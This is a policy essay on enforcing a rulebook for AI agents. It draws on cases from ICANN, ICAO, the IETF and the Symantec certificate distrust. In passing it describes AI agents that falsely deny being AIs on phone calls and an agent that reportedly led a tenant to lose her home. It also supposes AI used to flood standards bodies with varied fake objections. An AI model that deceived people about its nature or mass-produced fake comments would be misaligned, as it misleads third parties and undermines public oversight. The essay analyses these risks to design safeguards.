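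By Google's estimate, Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of the web's valid certificates in 2015. That September, Google discovered that Symantec staff had issued test certificates for google.com without permission, and it later required Symantec to record all new certificates in public logs. In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched such logs and found over a hundred more suspicious certificates. After an investigation, Google's engineers said in March that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and misleading, and said only 127 certificates were at fault.

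Google went ahead regardless, and its Chrome browser stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and began rejecting the rest that October. Mozilla adopted a similar plan but postponed the last step because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites had still not replaced their certificates. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in the company.

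No court or treaty was involved, and the rule Symantec broke was about conduct, specifically how carefully a company does its checks. This is the best evidence that a private control point could work for agents. It also shows that a company's treatment depends heavily on its size. DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, lost the browsers' trust in 2011 within days of the news that hackers had used it to issue false certificates, and it was bankrupt within a month. Browser makers gave Symantec more than a year because so many websites relied on it. An AI developer whose model ran a third of the world's agents could expect similar patience.

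Browser makers' power to enforce the rules has also given them the power to write them. In 2019 most certificate authorities voted against a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months, although the browser makers supported it. A few months later Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject longer-lasting certificates, and the industry had to comply. When Apple proposed a limit of 47 days in 2025, no authority voted against it. Google also has a conflict of interest, because it started its own certificate authority two months before it acted against Symantec. Symantec could argue with Google in public but had no independent body to appeal to.

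Apple and Google might be able to play the same role for agents, since their software runs on almost every smartphone. A phone could silence calls from any agent that failed to identify itself, or warn its owner. But to shut out every dishonest agent, the phone would have to treat as suspect every caller who had not proved they were human, including Strauss's regular customers. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for, but strict enforcement would also affect people who don't use agents.

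### Testing the control points

How many agents must comply depends on the rule. The disclosure rule helps restaurants even if some agents break it, but a rule against helping people build weapons could fail if a single altered copy of a capable model breaks it.

Researchers could test the disclosure rule by trying to trace several hundred calls in which an agent denied being an AI. They would send complaints to the phone company, the host and the developer, then record how often anyone could identify the operator and stop its calls, and how many of those operators were calling again a month later. Where the agents were running would also matter. If nearly all were on the servers of a few developers and hosts, an agreement among those companies might be enough. If many were on operators' own machines, enforcement would have to come from the phone network.

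A phone company could then test rejecting unlabelled automated calls in one country for six months. The phone network would be a workable control point for calls if operators began labelling their agents and the company blocked few human callers by mistake, though email would still need its own control point. The network would not be workable if operators simply made their agents sound more human, or if restaurants lost real customers.

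## When governments overrode these bodies

A phone company that rejected unlabelled calls from AI agents would still have to obey the government that licenses it. If that government wanted its own agents exempt, the company would probably let them through, even if an international rulebook forbade it. ICANN, ICAO and the IETF have all dealt with governments that disliked a rule or decision. Some of those governments got it changed, and others ignored it.

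### The .xxx domain

In March 2004, ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a top-level domain for pornography. It argued that parents could easily filter such addresses. ICANN wanted each new domain of this type to serve a clearly defined community, and its outside evaluators thought that pornographers weren't one. The board still voted on 1 June 2005, by six to three with two abstentions, to negotiate a contract with ICM. Vinton Cerf, then the board's chair, told governments that ICANN should not get involved in content.

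No government had objected before the vote. When several complained in July, the American delegate replied that they had had several opportunities to raise questions. The United States then changed its position. Religious groups such as Focus on the Family organised a protest, and on 11 August the Commerce Department wrote to Cerf that it had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails expressing concern.

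The letter asked only for more time, but the department still had to approve changes to the root zone. According to a later review panel's declaration, which ICANN (2016) filed as an exhibit in another case, there were signs within the department that .xxx would not be added without American consent. Other governments had their own reasons to object. Sweden considered pornography incompatible with gender equality, and Canada feared that policing .xxx would turn ICANN into a content regulator. In March 2007 the board rejected the application by nine votes to five, with one abstention.

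ICM became the first company to use ICANN's independent review process, and in February 2010 it won by two to one. CircleID's *XXX Saga Continues* (2010) quotes the panel as finding "ground for questioning the neutral and objective performance of the Board". The extract in Tonkin's mailing-list post, *Independent Review Panel decision regarding .xxx*, shows that the ruling was only advisory at the time, but ICANN's board followed it. The board approved a contract in March 2011, almost six years after its first vote (ICANN, 2010), although several governments were still opposed.

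American pressure was probably one reason for the refusal, but it wasn't the only one. Cerf, who had supported negotiations in 2005, said he voted against ICM because he had come to doubt that it could control the sites using .xxx. Parts of the pornography industry had also turned against the proposed domain.

### The .amazon domain

The retailer Amazon applied for the top-level domain .amazon in 2012. ICANN's rules for that round of applications protected the names of countries and some regions but not rivers, so they did not rule out .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to the Amazon region and its peoples.

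The two countries needed the Governmental Advisory Committee to give consensus advice against the application, but the United States blocked this in April 2013. In July, a month after Edward Snowden's leaks had embarrassed the US government, it announced that it would stay neutral. The committee then advised ICANN to reject the application, and the board did so in May 2014.

Amazon won an independent review in 2017, again by two to one. The panel found that ICANN's board had relied on the governments' advice without checking for itself whether there was a good public policy reason to refuse. ICANN then encouraged Amazon to negotiate with the eight states of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization. The states wanted a share in governing the domain, while Amazon offered to set aside some names for them. When the talks failed, the board accepted Amazon's terms over the states' objections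 in May 2019. The domain entered the root zone the following year, after the governments had delayed it by several years.

### Privacy law and the WHOIS directory

The European Union changed an ICANN rule much faster. ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish the name, postal address, email address and telephone number of every domain holder in a directory called WHOIS. Police, trademark lawyers and security researchers used it to find out who ran a website. Spammers and stalkers could use it too, and European privacy regulators had been complaining about the directory since at least 2003.

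The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect on 25 May 2018, allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. It applied to the registrars, so one that kept publishing its European customers' home addresses risked a fine far larger than anything ICANN could impose. Eight days before the law took effect, ICANN's board adopted an emergency rule that let registrars hide most personal details.

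ICANN then tried to save part of the old system by suing EPAG, a German registrar that had announced it would stop collecting details of separate administrative and technical contacts for each domain. A court in Bonn refused ICANN's request within a week, and ICANN's appeals also failed. The governments' committee at ICANN, which includes EU states, had advised it in March to keep the existing directory as far as possible, but this advice made little difference once a law with large fines conflicted with it.

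An override can make some people better off and others worse off. A woman hiding from her ex-husband would be safer with a website under the European rule than under ICANN's, but someone trying to trace a fraudulent shop now has to ask the registrar for the owner's details and may not get them.

### Ukraine's request

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Fedorov (2022), wrote to ask ICANN for strict sanctions on Russia in the domain name system. He asked it to revoke .ru, .рф and .su, temporarily or permanently, and to help revoke the security certificates of websites that used them, among other requests (Digital Watch, *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*).

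ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority", as Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* reports. He added that ICANN's work on country domains is mostly checking requests from the country concerned. Agreed policy did not let it disconnect a country on its own initiative, according to the letter quoted in internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022). The organisation that hands out internet addresses in Europe also declared itself neutral.

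This refusal held partly because few of those involved wanted ICANN to agree. Cutting off .ru would have made it harder for Russians to reach independent websites as well as official ones, and given every other government a reason to build its own root zone. Ukraine had no power over ICANN. The United States did, because ICANN is a California corporation bound by American sanctions, but the US government wanted Russians to stay online. In April 2022 the US Treasury exempted most internet communications from its sanctions on Russia.

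In an earlier court case with the same outcome, victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran asked American courts to make ICANN hand over Iran's domain, .ir. The US government sided with ICANN, and an appeals court rejected the claim in 2016, partly because a transfer could harm people who used the domain. ICANN has therefore never had to choose between a neutral policy on country domains and a direct order from the US government.

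### Belarus and the false bomb threat

ICAO's cases are more serious because states broke the Chicago Convention itself. Under Article 4, each state agrees not to use civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the treaty's aims. On 23 May 2021, Ryanair flight FR4978 was crossing Belarus on its way from Athens to Vilnius when air traffic controllers falsely told the crew there was a bomb on board. The crew landed in Minsk, where police arrested Roman Protasevich, an opposition journalist, and his girlfriend. Belarus could do this without any influence inside ICAO because it controlled the airspace, the radio and the airport.

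Four days later, ICAO's Council ordered an investigation by eight ICAO staff members. ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) records that by January 2022 they had established that the threat was deliberately false, but that Belarus had left gaps in the evidence. The Council asked them to gather more evidence. In July the Council concluded that senior Belarusian officials had ordered the message, and that autumn ICAO's Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, condemned Belarus.

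According to ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2025), Belarus had still not reported any action to put things right by June 2025. The European Union had penalized Belarus within two weeks of the diversion, long before ICAO finished its investigation, by closing EU airspace and airports to Belarusian airlines.

### Russia's leased aircraft

Article 18 of the Chicago Convention allows an aircraft only one valid registration at a time. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western sanctions required leasing companies to take back the aircraft they had leased to Russian airlines, and Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates of the many that were registered there. On 19 March 2022, Russia issued Decree 411, which let its airlines add the aircraft to the Russian register without proof that they had been removed from their previous one.

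Irish leasing companies owned 515 of these aircraft, worth about $10 billion, according to ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022). The same document quotes Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, as saying that Russia "would remain without aviation" if it returned the aircraft. The aircraft were in Russia, so their owners could not simply collect them.

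ICAO responded to Russia faster than it had responded to Belarus. On 18 March it shared with regulators a list of aircraft that might be flying without valid certificates. Ten days later it asked Russia how it ensured that aircraft had been removed from their old registers before adding them to its own. When Russia provided no evidence, ICAO recorded a significant safety concern on 15 June, the same public warning that three African states now have. Russia submitted a paper to ICAO calling the warning political.

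The warning and the lack of valid papers made some foreign trips risky. In June 2022 a Sri Lankan court stopped an Aeroflot Airbus from leaving Colombo at the request of its Irish owner. The court suspended the order a few days later, and the aircraft flew home. AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* mentions a Chinese ban on aircraft with two registrations. That would mean a government friendly to Russia protected the registration rule because its own aviation depends on it.

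Russia also lost its seat on ICAO's Council in October 2022, when it won 80 votes for re-election, six short of the number it needed, according to Travel Weekly's *Russia loses spot on U.N. aviation group's governing council*. The campaign site Leave Russia (2025) reports that Russia lost again in September 2025. But the leased aircraft kept flying inside Russia and to some friendly countries. Reuters' *Russia asks UN aviation agency ICAO to ease sanctions over safety concerns* (2025) reported in September 2025 that Russian airlines were still getting parts indirectly for more than 700 jets, mostly made by Airbus and Boeing. Several leasing companies eventually recovered money through insurance claims and settlements, which ICAO had no power to order.

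Russia has also accused other states of overriding the treaty, bringing a case at ICAO against 37 states that had closed their airspace to its aircraft and imposed aviation sanctions. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, suggests that Russia probably wanted concessions on the sanctions, and that the dispute could test the Council's ability to reach a decision at all.

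### The finding on flight MH17

After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, ICAO's members added Article 3 bis to the Convention, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia at ICAO in March 2022.

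On 12 May 2025, almost 11 years after the crash, the Council voted that Russia had breached the Convention. ICAO announced that this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between states. The Council issued its reasons on 30 June.

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, on 18 September 2025. AP (2025) reported that Russia contested the decision "on all grounds", including the facts and the procedure. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia's main legal argument is that the whole Convention does not apply to armed conflict, because Article 89 preserves states' freedom of action in case of war. The Council took the narrower view that using weapons in line with the UN Charter or the laws of war does not breach Article 3 bis.

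Pezzano (2026), in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, argues that a state that illegally starts a war should not be able to use the war to escape its treaty duties. He accepts that this would be hard to apply to MH17. The UN General Assembly condemned the 2022 invasion as aggression, but no comparable ruling covers the fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

Under Article 86, which ICAO reproduces on its website, an appeal to the court suspends any Council decision except one about whether an airline is obeying the Convention. Those decisions stay in force unless the Council decides otherwise. *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026), issued by five governments in September and published on Government.nl, notes the appeal but no judgment. *Russia Intends to Expose the Bias of MH17 Investigators in the UN Court* (2026), from the Russian news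 agency PRIME, reports that Russia's foreign ministry said on 5 November that the finding was still suspended and that the case had moved on to its merits. The court upheld the Council's jurisdiction in appeals in 1972 and 2020, but those cases did not depend on what a state may do with weapons in wartime.

If Russia loses and still refuses to comply, it could lose its votes. ICAO lists only one other penalty, an airspace ban on defiant airlines, and both apply only under the procedure for disputes between states. The condemnations of Belarus and of Russia's aircraft registrations came under a different article, which lets the Council report a breach to the Assembly but carries no penalty. ICAO could therefore establish facts that a government denied and warn every regulator about unsafe aircraft, but it could not force a government to free a passenger or return an airliner.

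### Taiwan's exclusion

Taiwan's government helped found ICAO, as the Republic of China. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and ICAO did the same within weeks. Taiwan still runs one of Asia's busiest blocks of airspace, but it cannot vote on ICAO's rules or attend the meetings where they are written.

The one recent exception came in 2013, when China agreed that Taiwan could attend the Assembly as a guest under the name "Chinese Taipei". In 2016 Taiwan elected a president who did not accept Beijing's formula for relations between the two sides, and it has not been invited to an Assembly since, including that year's. To keep Taiwan out, China only had to insist on its view of who counts as a state, which the UN system had already accepted, and did not have to change any aviation rules.

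Taiwan is not a member of ICAO but follows its standards, which it gets indirectly, because its airlines want to land in other countries. A rulebook for AI agents modelled on ICAO would probably put Taiwan's 23 million people in the same position, able to copy the rules but with no formal right to propose one or to see another country's audit. ICANN and the IETF handle this better. Taiwan sits on ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee as Chinese Taipei, although China stayed away from the committee for most of the 2000s, and Taiwanese engineers take part in the IETF like anyone else.

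### Steering and ignoring the IETF

States have little reason to overrule the IETF, because nobody has to use its standards. It is often easier to influence the products people build with them.

Encryption needs random numbers that nobody can guess. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published four methods for generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. This method starts from two fixed points on a mathematical curve. A year later, the Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. An eavesdropper with that number could use about 32 bytes of output to predict everything the generator would produce next, including the keys that protect a connection.

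The NSA could benefit from NIST's approval of Dual_EC, a random number generator, without winning an argument at the IETF, because the IETF's main encryption protocol lets software makers choose the generator. Companies needed approved products to sell encryption to the US government, which gave them a reason to offer NIST's methods. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had also accepted $10 million in an NSA contract that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

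An NSA employee had also co-written a 2008 IETF proposal to make connections reveal more random data. Researchers later calculated that this would have made attacks on Dual_EC much faster. The IETF never adopted the proposal as a standard. After the Snowden leaks, NIST advised against using Dual_EC, and it dropped the method in 2014. By then the United States no longer had sole control of the weakness. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced one of Dual_EC's fixed points, apparently to read the traffic.

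A government could also weaken the disclosure rule quietly. Suppose it paid for the software that checks agents' signed replies, and the software accepted false credentials from the government's intelligence service. The rule's text would not change, and the restaurant would see a valid company name.

Filtering is a more open way for a government to override a standards body. IETF participants have worked for years on a way to keep the networks that carry a person's traffic from seeing which website that person is visiting. In the summer of 2020, researchers found that China's national filters were dropping any connection that used an early version. People in China could not use the design, even though the engineers could keep improving it.

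Russia has gone further. A 2019 law provides for a national domain name system under government control, and a Russian internet provider that has to use it can receive different answers from those in ICANN's root zone. CircleID's *Internet Governance* quotes a 2025 notice in which the Russian regulator warned of possible restrictions on foreign companies that host records for Russian domains, and of a need to move to approved Russian providers. The essay also raises the concern that a US president might order American companies to withhold digital services during a trade dispute. Gregory Francis, a consultant, argues in CircleID's *Three Views of Multistakeholder Leadership in the Age of Sovereignty* that ICANN will have to persuade governments that the domain name system will stay available whatever happens in national politics.

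### Which levers worked

The table sorts the cases by what the government cared about and the means it used.

| Case | Subject | Lever | Did the government get its way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| .xxx | Morality | Advice, and American control of the root | For about six years |
| .amazon | Territory | Advice | For several years |
| WHOIS | Privacy | Law binding registrars | Yes, almost at once |
| Ukraine's request | Security | None | No |
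| Ryanair diversion | Security | Control of airspace | Yes, at the cost of access to the EU |
| Leased aircraft | Security | Possession of the aircraft | Largely, at some cost abroad |
| MH17 | Security | Appeal to a court | Undecided |
| Taiwan | Territory | Rules on who counts as a state | Yes |
| Dual_EC | Security | Purchasing and government standards | Until the leaks |
| National filtering | Political control | Law binding networks | Yes, at home |

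Governments were most effective when they had power over the companies that carry out a body's rules. The EU needed no votes at ICANN because it could fine registrars. Advice alone caused delay, and in both cases ICANN's independent reviewers eventually helped to undo its effect. A government that controlled users or territory could do as it liked at home, but other states could penalize it when its aircraft or companies went abroad.

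Legal power over the body itself is rarer, because usually only the host country has it. The United States gave up its special role in the root zone in 2016, but ICANN still has to obey American courts and sanctions. California also has power over ICANN as a non-profit, and the state's attorney general intervened in the dispute over the sale of .org.

Overrides are less common than these famous cases suggest. ICANN added more than 1,200 top-level domains after its 2012 round, and governments fought hard over only a few of them. ICAO regularly amends its technical standards without anyone appealing to a court. Governments stepped in when a decision affected something they already considered theirs to decide, especially security, morality, territory or privacy.

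### What a rulebook for agents would touch

Governments are fairly unlikely to override a rule against lying about prices, since almost all of them already forbid fraud. Few of them object to the first half of the disclosure rule, which requires agents to admit to being AIs, except in security work. Police forces might want agents that pose as children to catch abusers, and they and the intelligence services would probably demand an exemption like the Chicago Convention's.

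The second half, naming someone answerable, raises the same privacy-law problem that defeated WHOIS. European data protection law covers people, not companies, so an agent could usually name a company freely. But a self-employed plumber whose agent orders parts might have to give her own name. A rule that let the agent name the firm running it instead, and disclosed her details only to regulators, would be much less likely to fail in a European court.

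Even the format of a signed marker could cause a dispute over territory. In 2018 China's aviation regulator told foreign airlines to stop listing Taiwan as a separate country on their websites, and most complied because they wanted to keep flying to China. A field for the responsible company's country would invite the same demand. Leaving the field out would avoid this but would make it harder for Dave Strauss to find the right regulator.

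Governments would be far more likely to override rules on what agents may say about sex, religion or elections. They disagree about those subjects, and some would use the rulebook against their critics. It would be wise to leave those subjects out of a first rulebook.

Even narrow rules would depend on companies that governments can command. American developers make the leading closed models, and Chinese companies make many of the best open ones. In June, US government restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw two models. If a rulebook relied on model developers to cut off dishonest operators, the US government could order American developers to keep serving an operator it favoured, whatever other members had agreed. Enforcement through phone companies would spread that power among more governments, because each one licenses its own phone companies.

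### Can a body survive being overridden?

Defenders of these bodies can reply that all of them survived. Domain names kept working while ICANN argued about .xxx and when it hid the WHOIS data. Russia remains a member of ICAO, and its pilots still follow the common rules when they fly abroad. China filters the web on networks that run on the IETF's protocols. On this view, states can override a few peripheral decisions without much damage if they leave the technical core alone, which they usually do because they need it themselves.

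That is a good argument for the existing bodies, but it only partly applies to agents. A registry of agents and a standard marker would be a core of this kind, useful to governments and companies even where they disagree about conduct. A body could keep running both while one state exempted its police and another refused to punish its exporters. But this would not protect a restaurant owner from calls by the exempt agents. Aviation's shared core includes the rules that stop aircraft from colliding, whereas most of the protection for third parties affected by agents comes from the conduct rules that states would find easiest to drop.

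Governments will soon be able to use early warnings to object to .agent registration rules that make someone answerable for each agent. If none does, naming a responsible party is probably less sensitive than the WHOIS fight suggests. The court's judgment on MH17 will also come soon. If the court upholds the Council, Russia still refuses to comply, and the Assembly suspends its vote, a treaty body will have shown that it can penalise a major power, though only after many years.

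Researchers could learn more by recording the subject of every ICANN consensus policy and every amendment to ICAO's standards since 2000, and whether any government blocked it, ignored it or forced a change. If governments rarely did so outside security, morality, territory and privacy, a rulebook limited to honest commercial dealing would have good prospects.

To test how governments use exemptions, a group of them could try the disclosure rule for two years and publish every exemption they granted. If the exemptions covered only police and intelligence work, they would barely affect most restaurants. If governments began to exempt state-owned companies or exporters, the rule would protect third parties only from agents whose owners lacked political connections.

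## Who takes part and whose interests prevail

If governments exempted their exporters from the disclosure rule, restaurant owners and tenants would be harmed, but hardly any of them would hear about the meeting. Most decisions about a rulebook for agents would be like this. Developers and principals know in advance that a rule will affect them and can send staff to argue about it. Laura Mack had no reason to think about rules for AI agents until, by her account, an agent caused her to lose her home.

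Anyone can comment on a proposal at the IETF or ICANN, and every state has a vote at the ITU. Whether people like Mack would benefit from this depends on who takes part and whose objections change the text.

### Who writes the IETF's drafts

The most influential tenth of the IETF's participants wrote 32 to 42 per cent of its drafts each year from 2010 to 2019. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a sign that formal openness may not spread power widely. The figure comes from *The Web We Weave*, in which Khare, Karan and colleagues analysed 2.1 million emails sent to the IETF's public lists between 2000 and 2019. They linked two people whenever one replied to the other, then measured influence by how often each person lay on the shortest path between two others. Someone who regularly talks to both routing engineers and security experts would score highly. The top tenth also sent nearly 44 per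 cent of the emails.

Anyone can submit a draft, but only about 15 per cent become RFCs, so whose drafts working groups adopt matters more than who submits them. Khare and colleagues tried to predict adoption for 11,632 drafts. Given one adopted draft and one rejected one, a model using only the authors' influence would pick the adopted one about two times in three. Drafts with an author from Cisco were also more likely to be adopted, and those with an author from China Mobile were less likely. Working groups may favour people they know, or experienced people may write better drafts, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

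In many volunteer projects, a tenth of the people do a third of the work. Who employs the draft authors matters more to third parties. Between 2015 and 2019, about 250 of the 915 authors in the most influential fifth worked for Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper, which all sell network equipment. These companies compete and can block one another's bad ideas, but none has much reason to represent third parties such as tenants.

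The IETF has become less dependent on its most influential participants. In the early 2000s, removing the top 5 per cent would have cut the main network of people who talk to one another by more than half. By the late 2010s, the same effect would have required removing 15 per cent. *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) found that working group chairs' share of the conversation rose from 25 to 35 per cent, but their share of active participants rose faster, from 6 to 10 per cent, so the average chair accounts for slightly less of the discussion than before. But Sodestream's *How Well Woven is the Web?* (2026), which covers the IETF and the W3C up to 2023, concludes that the community developing internet standards is broadly getting smaller.

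The W3C depends heavily on a few companies too. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) counted the representatives each member sent to W3C groups and found that the top four organisations, excluding invited experts, were all major browser makers.

These studies cover only people who took part. If a restaurant owner never joined a mailing list, analyzing its emails cannot show whether she stayed away because she was content, busy or unaware that the list existed.

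### Speaking for people who are absent

Advocates can try to represent her. *The Technology We Choose to Create* follows one such attempt at the IETF through 65 interviews and two years of observation. In October 2014, two human rights advocates proposed to study how internet protocols affect rights such as free expression, and to write guidelines that engineers could use. About 75 people actively took part, roughly a third each from industry, campaign groups and universities. They published the guidelines as RFC 8280 three years later, but few engineers used them.

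According to Cath, IETF engineers believe they cannot and should not prescribe how people use their protocols, so they thought the guidelines went too far. The disclosure rule would conflict with this belief because it is entirely about how people use agents. Cath has a stake in the debate. She is listed as a co-author of RFC 8280 and now works for ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that campaigns on internet standards. The guidelines may also have been hard to apply to a particular protocol.

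The way IETF participants treat each other may also keep people away. Cath (2026) argues in *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* that the IETF's confrontational style puts women and non-commercial participants at a disadvantage. Dan Sexton, a newcomer to the IETF, quotes her description of it as "procedurally open but in practice quite thorny". Cath named the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two similar groups as direct participants in internet governance. These groups work mainly on civil liberties and digital rights, and none exists to represent small businesses.

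*The Internet Infrastructure Has Never Been Open* goes further and argues that civil society groups may speak, which lends the process legitimacy, but cannot shape the result. Nottingham (2026) disagrees in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, arguing that powerful companies don't get their way automatically because competitors, technical experts and civil society scrutinise their proposals. The Vienna session on agents supports his view, since participants rejected the scope that engineers from Cisco, Huawei and other large companies had proposed. But blocking bad proposals is not enough to get the disclosure rule adopted, for which third parties would need other participants' support.

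Location trackers are a more hopeful example. Stalkers have hidden tags made for finding keys, such as Apple's AirTag, in victims' bags. These victims are third parties, because somebody else bought the tag. Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* lists the prevention of domestic violence committed through location tracking among the cases where civil society changed the IETF's technical work. However, Apple and Google had brought a specification for detecting unwanted tags to the IETF in 2023, after stalking cases had damaged the tags' reputation. Third parties did well in this case because the largest companies wanted much the same thing.

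### The sale of .org

Charities won a dispute at ICANN in 2020 against an opponent with far more money. Many of them use .org addresses, which the non-profit Public Interest Registry has run since 2003. The registry's parent is the Internet Society, which also supports the IETF.

In 2019 ICANN removed the limit on .org prices from the registry's contract, over charities' objections. *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (Becerra, 2020) reports that ICANN had received more than 3,000 comments against the change and six in favour. That November the Internet Society announced it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion, according to Digital Watch's *The .org controversy*. The sale would make the registry a profit-making company with $360 million of debt, and many of its customers expected it to raise prices as a result.

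Those customers had no vote on the sale. But the registry's contract required ICANN's consent, so opponents put pressure on ICANN, although it could not unreasonably withhold that consent. A total of 824 non-profits, including the Girl Scouts, signed a letter against the sale. Protesters delivered a petition outside ICANN's Los Angeles offices in January 2020, and the board held a public forum on the sale in March.

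ICANN is a California non-profit, so the state's attorney general supervises it. On 15 April 2020 Xavier Becerra, who then held the post, wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" of the .ORG acquisition, and promised to take whatever action was necessary to protect non-profits. CircleID's *The .ORG Acquisition Delayed Following California’s Attorney General Letter to ICANN* (2020) reports that the letter arrived hours before the board was due to decide, and that ICANN then postponed the decision.

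The board refused consent on 30 April. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) cites the debt, the loss of the safeguards that came with non-profit status and the lack of meaningful engagement with .org's users. A letter from the official who supervises ICANN must have made approval look much riskier, though the board had held about 30 briefings on the sale and might have refused anyway. The Internet Society complained that ICANN had "acted as a regulatory body it was never meant to be".

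So the charities affected the outcome, but they probably needed an official with legal power over ICANN to take their side. Evan Leibovitch (2025), writing on the mailing list of ICANN's users' committee, thought that ICANN's technical committees managed the naming infrastructure well. But he complained that its oversight of "memorable domain names", the part that companies sell to the public, was accountable "really to nobody outside ICANN except the California AG". Internet users outside California cannot vote for that attorney general. A treaty body for AI agents might lack even that check, because organisations such as the ITU generally have immunity from their host country's courts.

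### Bekele, Mok and the independent reviews

ICANN's own check on its decisions is independent review by outside arbitrators. Sophia Bekele argues that the record of these reviews proves the multistakeholder model can hide capture by companies or states. She has a personal stake, because her organisation, DotConnectAfrica, applied for the .africa domain in the 2012 round and lost it to a South African registry backed by the African Union.

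In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Bekele writes that complainants have brought more than a dozen reviews since that round, and that even the winners got little. Her own case partly supports this. In July 2015 the panel found that ICANN's board had acted inconsistently with its bylaws and recommended that her application for .africa go forward, but it did not award her the domain. ICANN resumed its evaluation, decided that she lacked the required support from African governments, and added .africa to the root zone under her rival in 2017. Bekele also alleges that documents from a later lawsuit revealed misconduct by ICANN's staff. By her account, no trial tested that evidence because the court held her company to its earlier argument that it had no right to sue.

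She also cites Dot Registry, which, like Agent Community, applied on behalf of a community. It won its review and $235,000 in fees but still didn't get .inc, .llc or .llp. The registrar Namecheap won on transparency, she writes, but ICANN left the disputed contracts as they were. Namecheap had also used ICANN's internal appeal to complain that nobody had published the criteria for judging the .org sale. The board rejected that complaint three weeks after it blocked the sale, as ICANN's *Consideration of BAMC's Recommendation on Reconsideration Request 20-1* (2020) records.

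These cases suggest that winning a review can change very little, which is a serious weakness. They are much weaker evidence of capture. ICM and Amazon both won reviews and eventually got their domains. African governments prevailed over a private applicant for .africa, while Amazon prevailed over eight governments, so the cases don't show that one group controls ICANN. ICANN has also won reviews, including Booking.com's challenge over .hotels in 2015. Only people with a grievance and enough money file for review (Bekele puts the legal fees in the millions), so the reviews can't show how often ICANN treats people fairly.

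More importantly for a rulebook on agents, all these claimants were organisations that sold domain names or wanted to run their own domain. If a body for agents copied the process, OpenAI could afford to use it but Laura Mack could not.

Bekele was replying to Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, who argues in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that ICANN's model works, though imperfectly, because it began in unusually good conditions. Large technology companies barely existed, the US government wanted to hand over the naming system, and fees on domain names could pay for wide participation. AI has none of these advantages. Governments treat it as a matter of national power, a few companies already dominate it, and nobody wants a single worldwide AI the way people wanted a single internet.

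Bekele took Mok to be recommending ICANN as a template for AI. Mok replied in the comments that he had argued the opposite, and she pointed out that he had called ICANN a "potential model" in 2024. Both now say nobody should copy ICANN. Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society and member of ICANN's nominating committee, still thinks AI should borrow the principle of sharing power. He admits that on his most cynical days he wouldn't completely object to calling civil society's role at ICANN "decorative", but says it at least had a role from the beginning. In *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (May 2026), Mok suggested "regulations with multistakeholder characteristics", meaning laws that governments make with much wider participation.

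### When AI writes the comments

Open participation has so far relied on comments taking effort to write. In 2017 the US communications regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with automated software. Most of the fake comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but an AI model could word each one differently.

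The IETF's rough consensus process offers some protection against mass email campaigns, because ten thousand emails making the same point count no more than one. But a working group has to answer each new objection, so an attacker could overwhelm it with many different ones. If someone had an AI send 500 different and plausible objections to the disclosure rule, volunteers would need about 167 hours to reply, at twenty minutes each. Chairs can suspend a disruptive person from a mailing list for up to 30 days, but the IETF doesn't check who people are, so the objections could come from 500 names.

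The same tools could help people whom open processes now leave out. A shopkeeper in Lusaka could ask a model to summarise two years of technical debate in her language and turn her complaint into a properly worded objection. A ban on AI-written comments would probably hurt her more than it would Cisco.

AI is already helping to write the official record. Orie Steele, a co-chair of the Vienna session on agents, used Anthropic's Claude to compile the draft minutes from human note-takers' minutes, the chat log and the slides. The IETF's minutes disclose this, name the model and leave the chairs responsible for the final version. This is close to the disclosure rule, and standards bodies could require the same of anyone who submits AI-written text. The requirement would not stop someone determined to cheat, but it would give chairs a reason to ignore a flood of AI-written comments submitted without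 disclosure.

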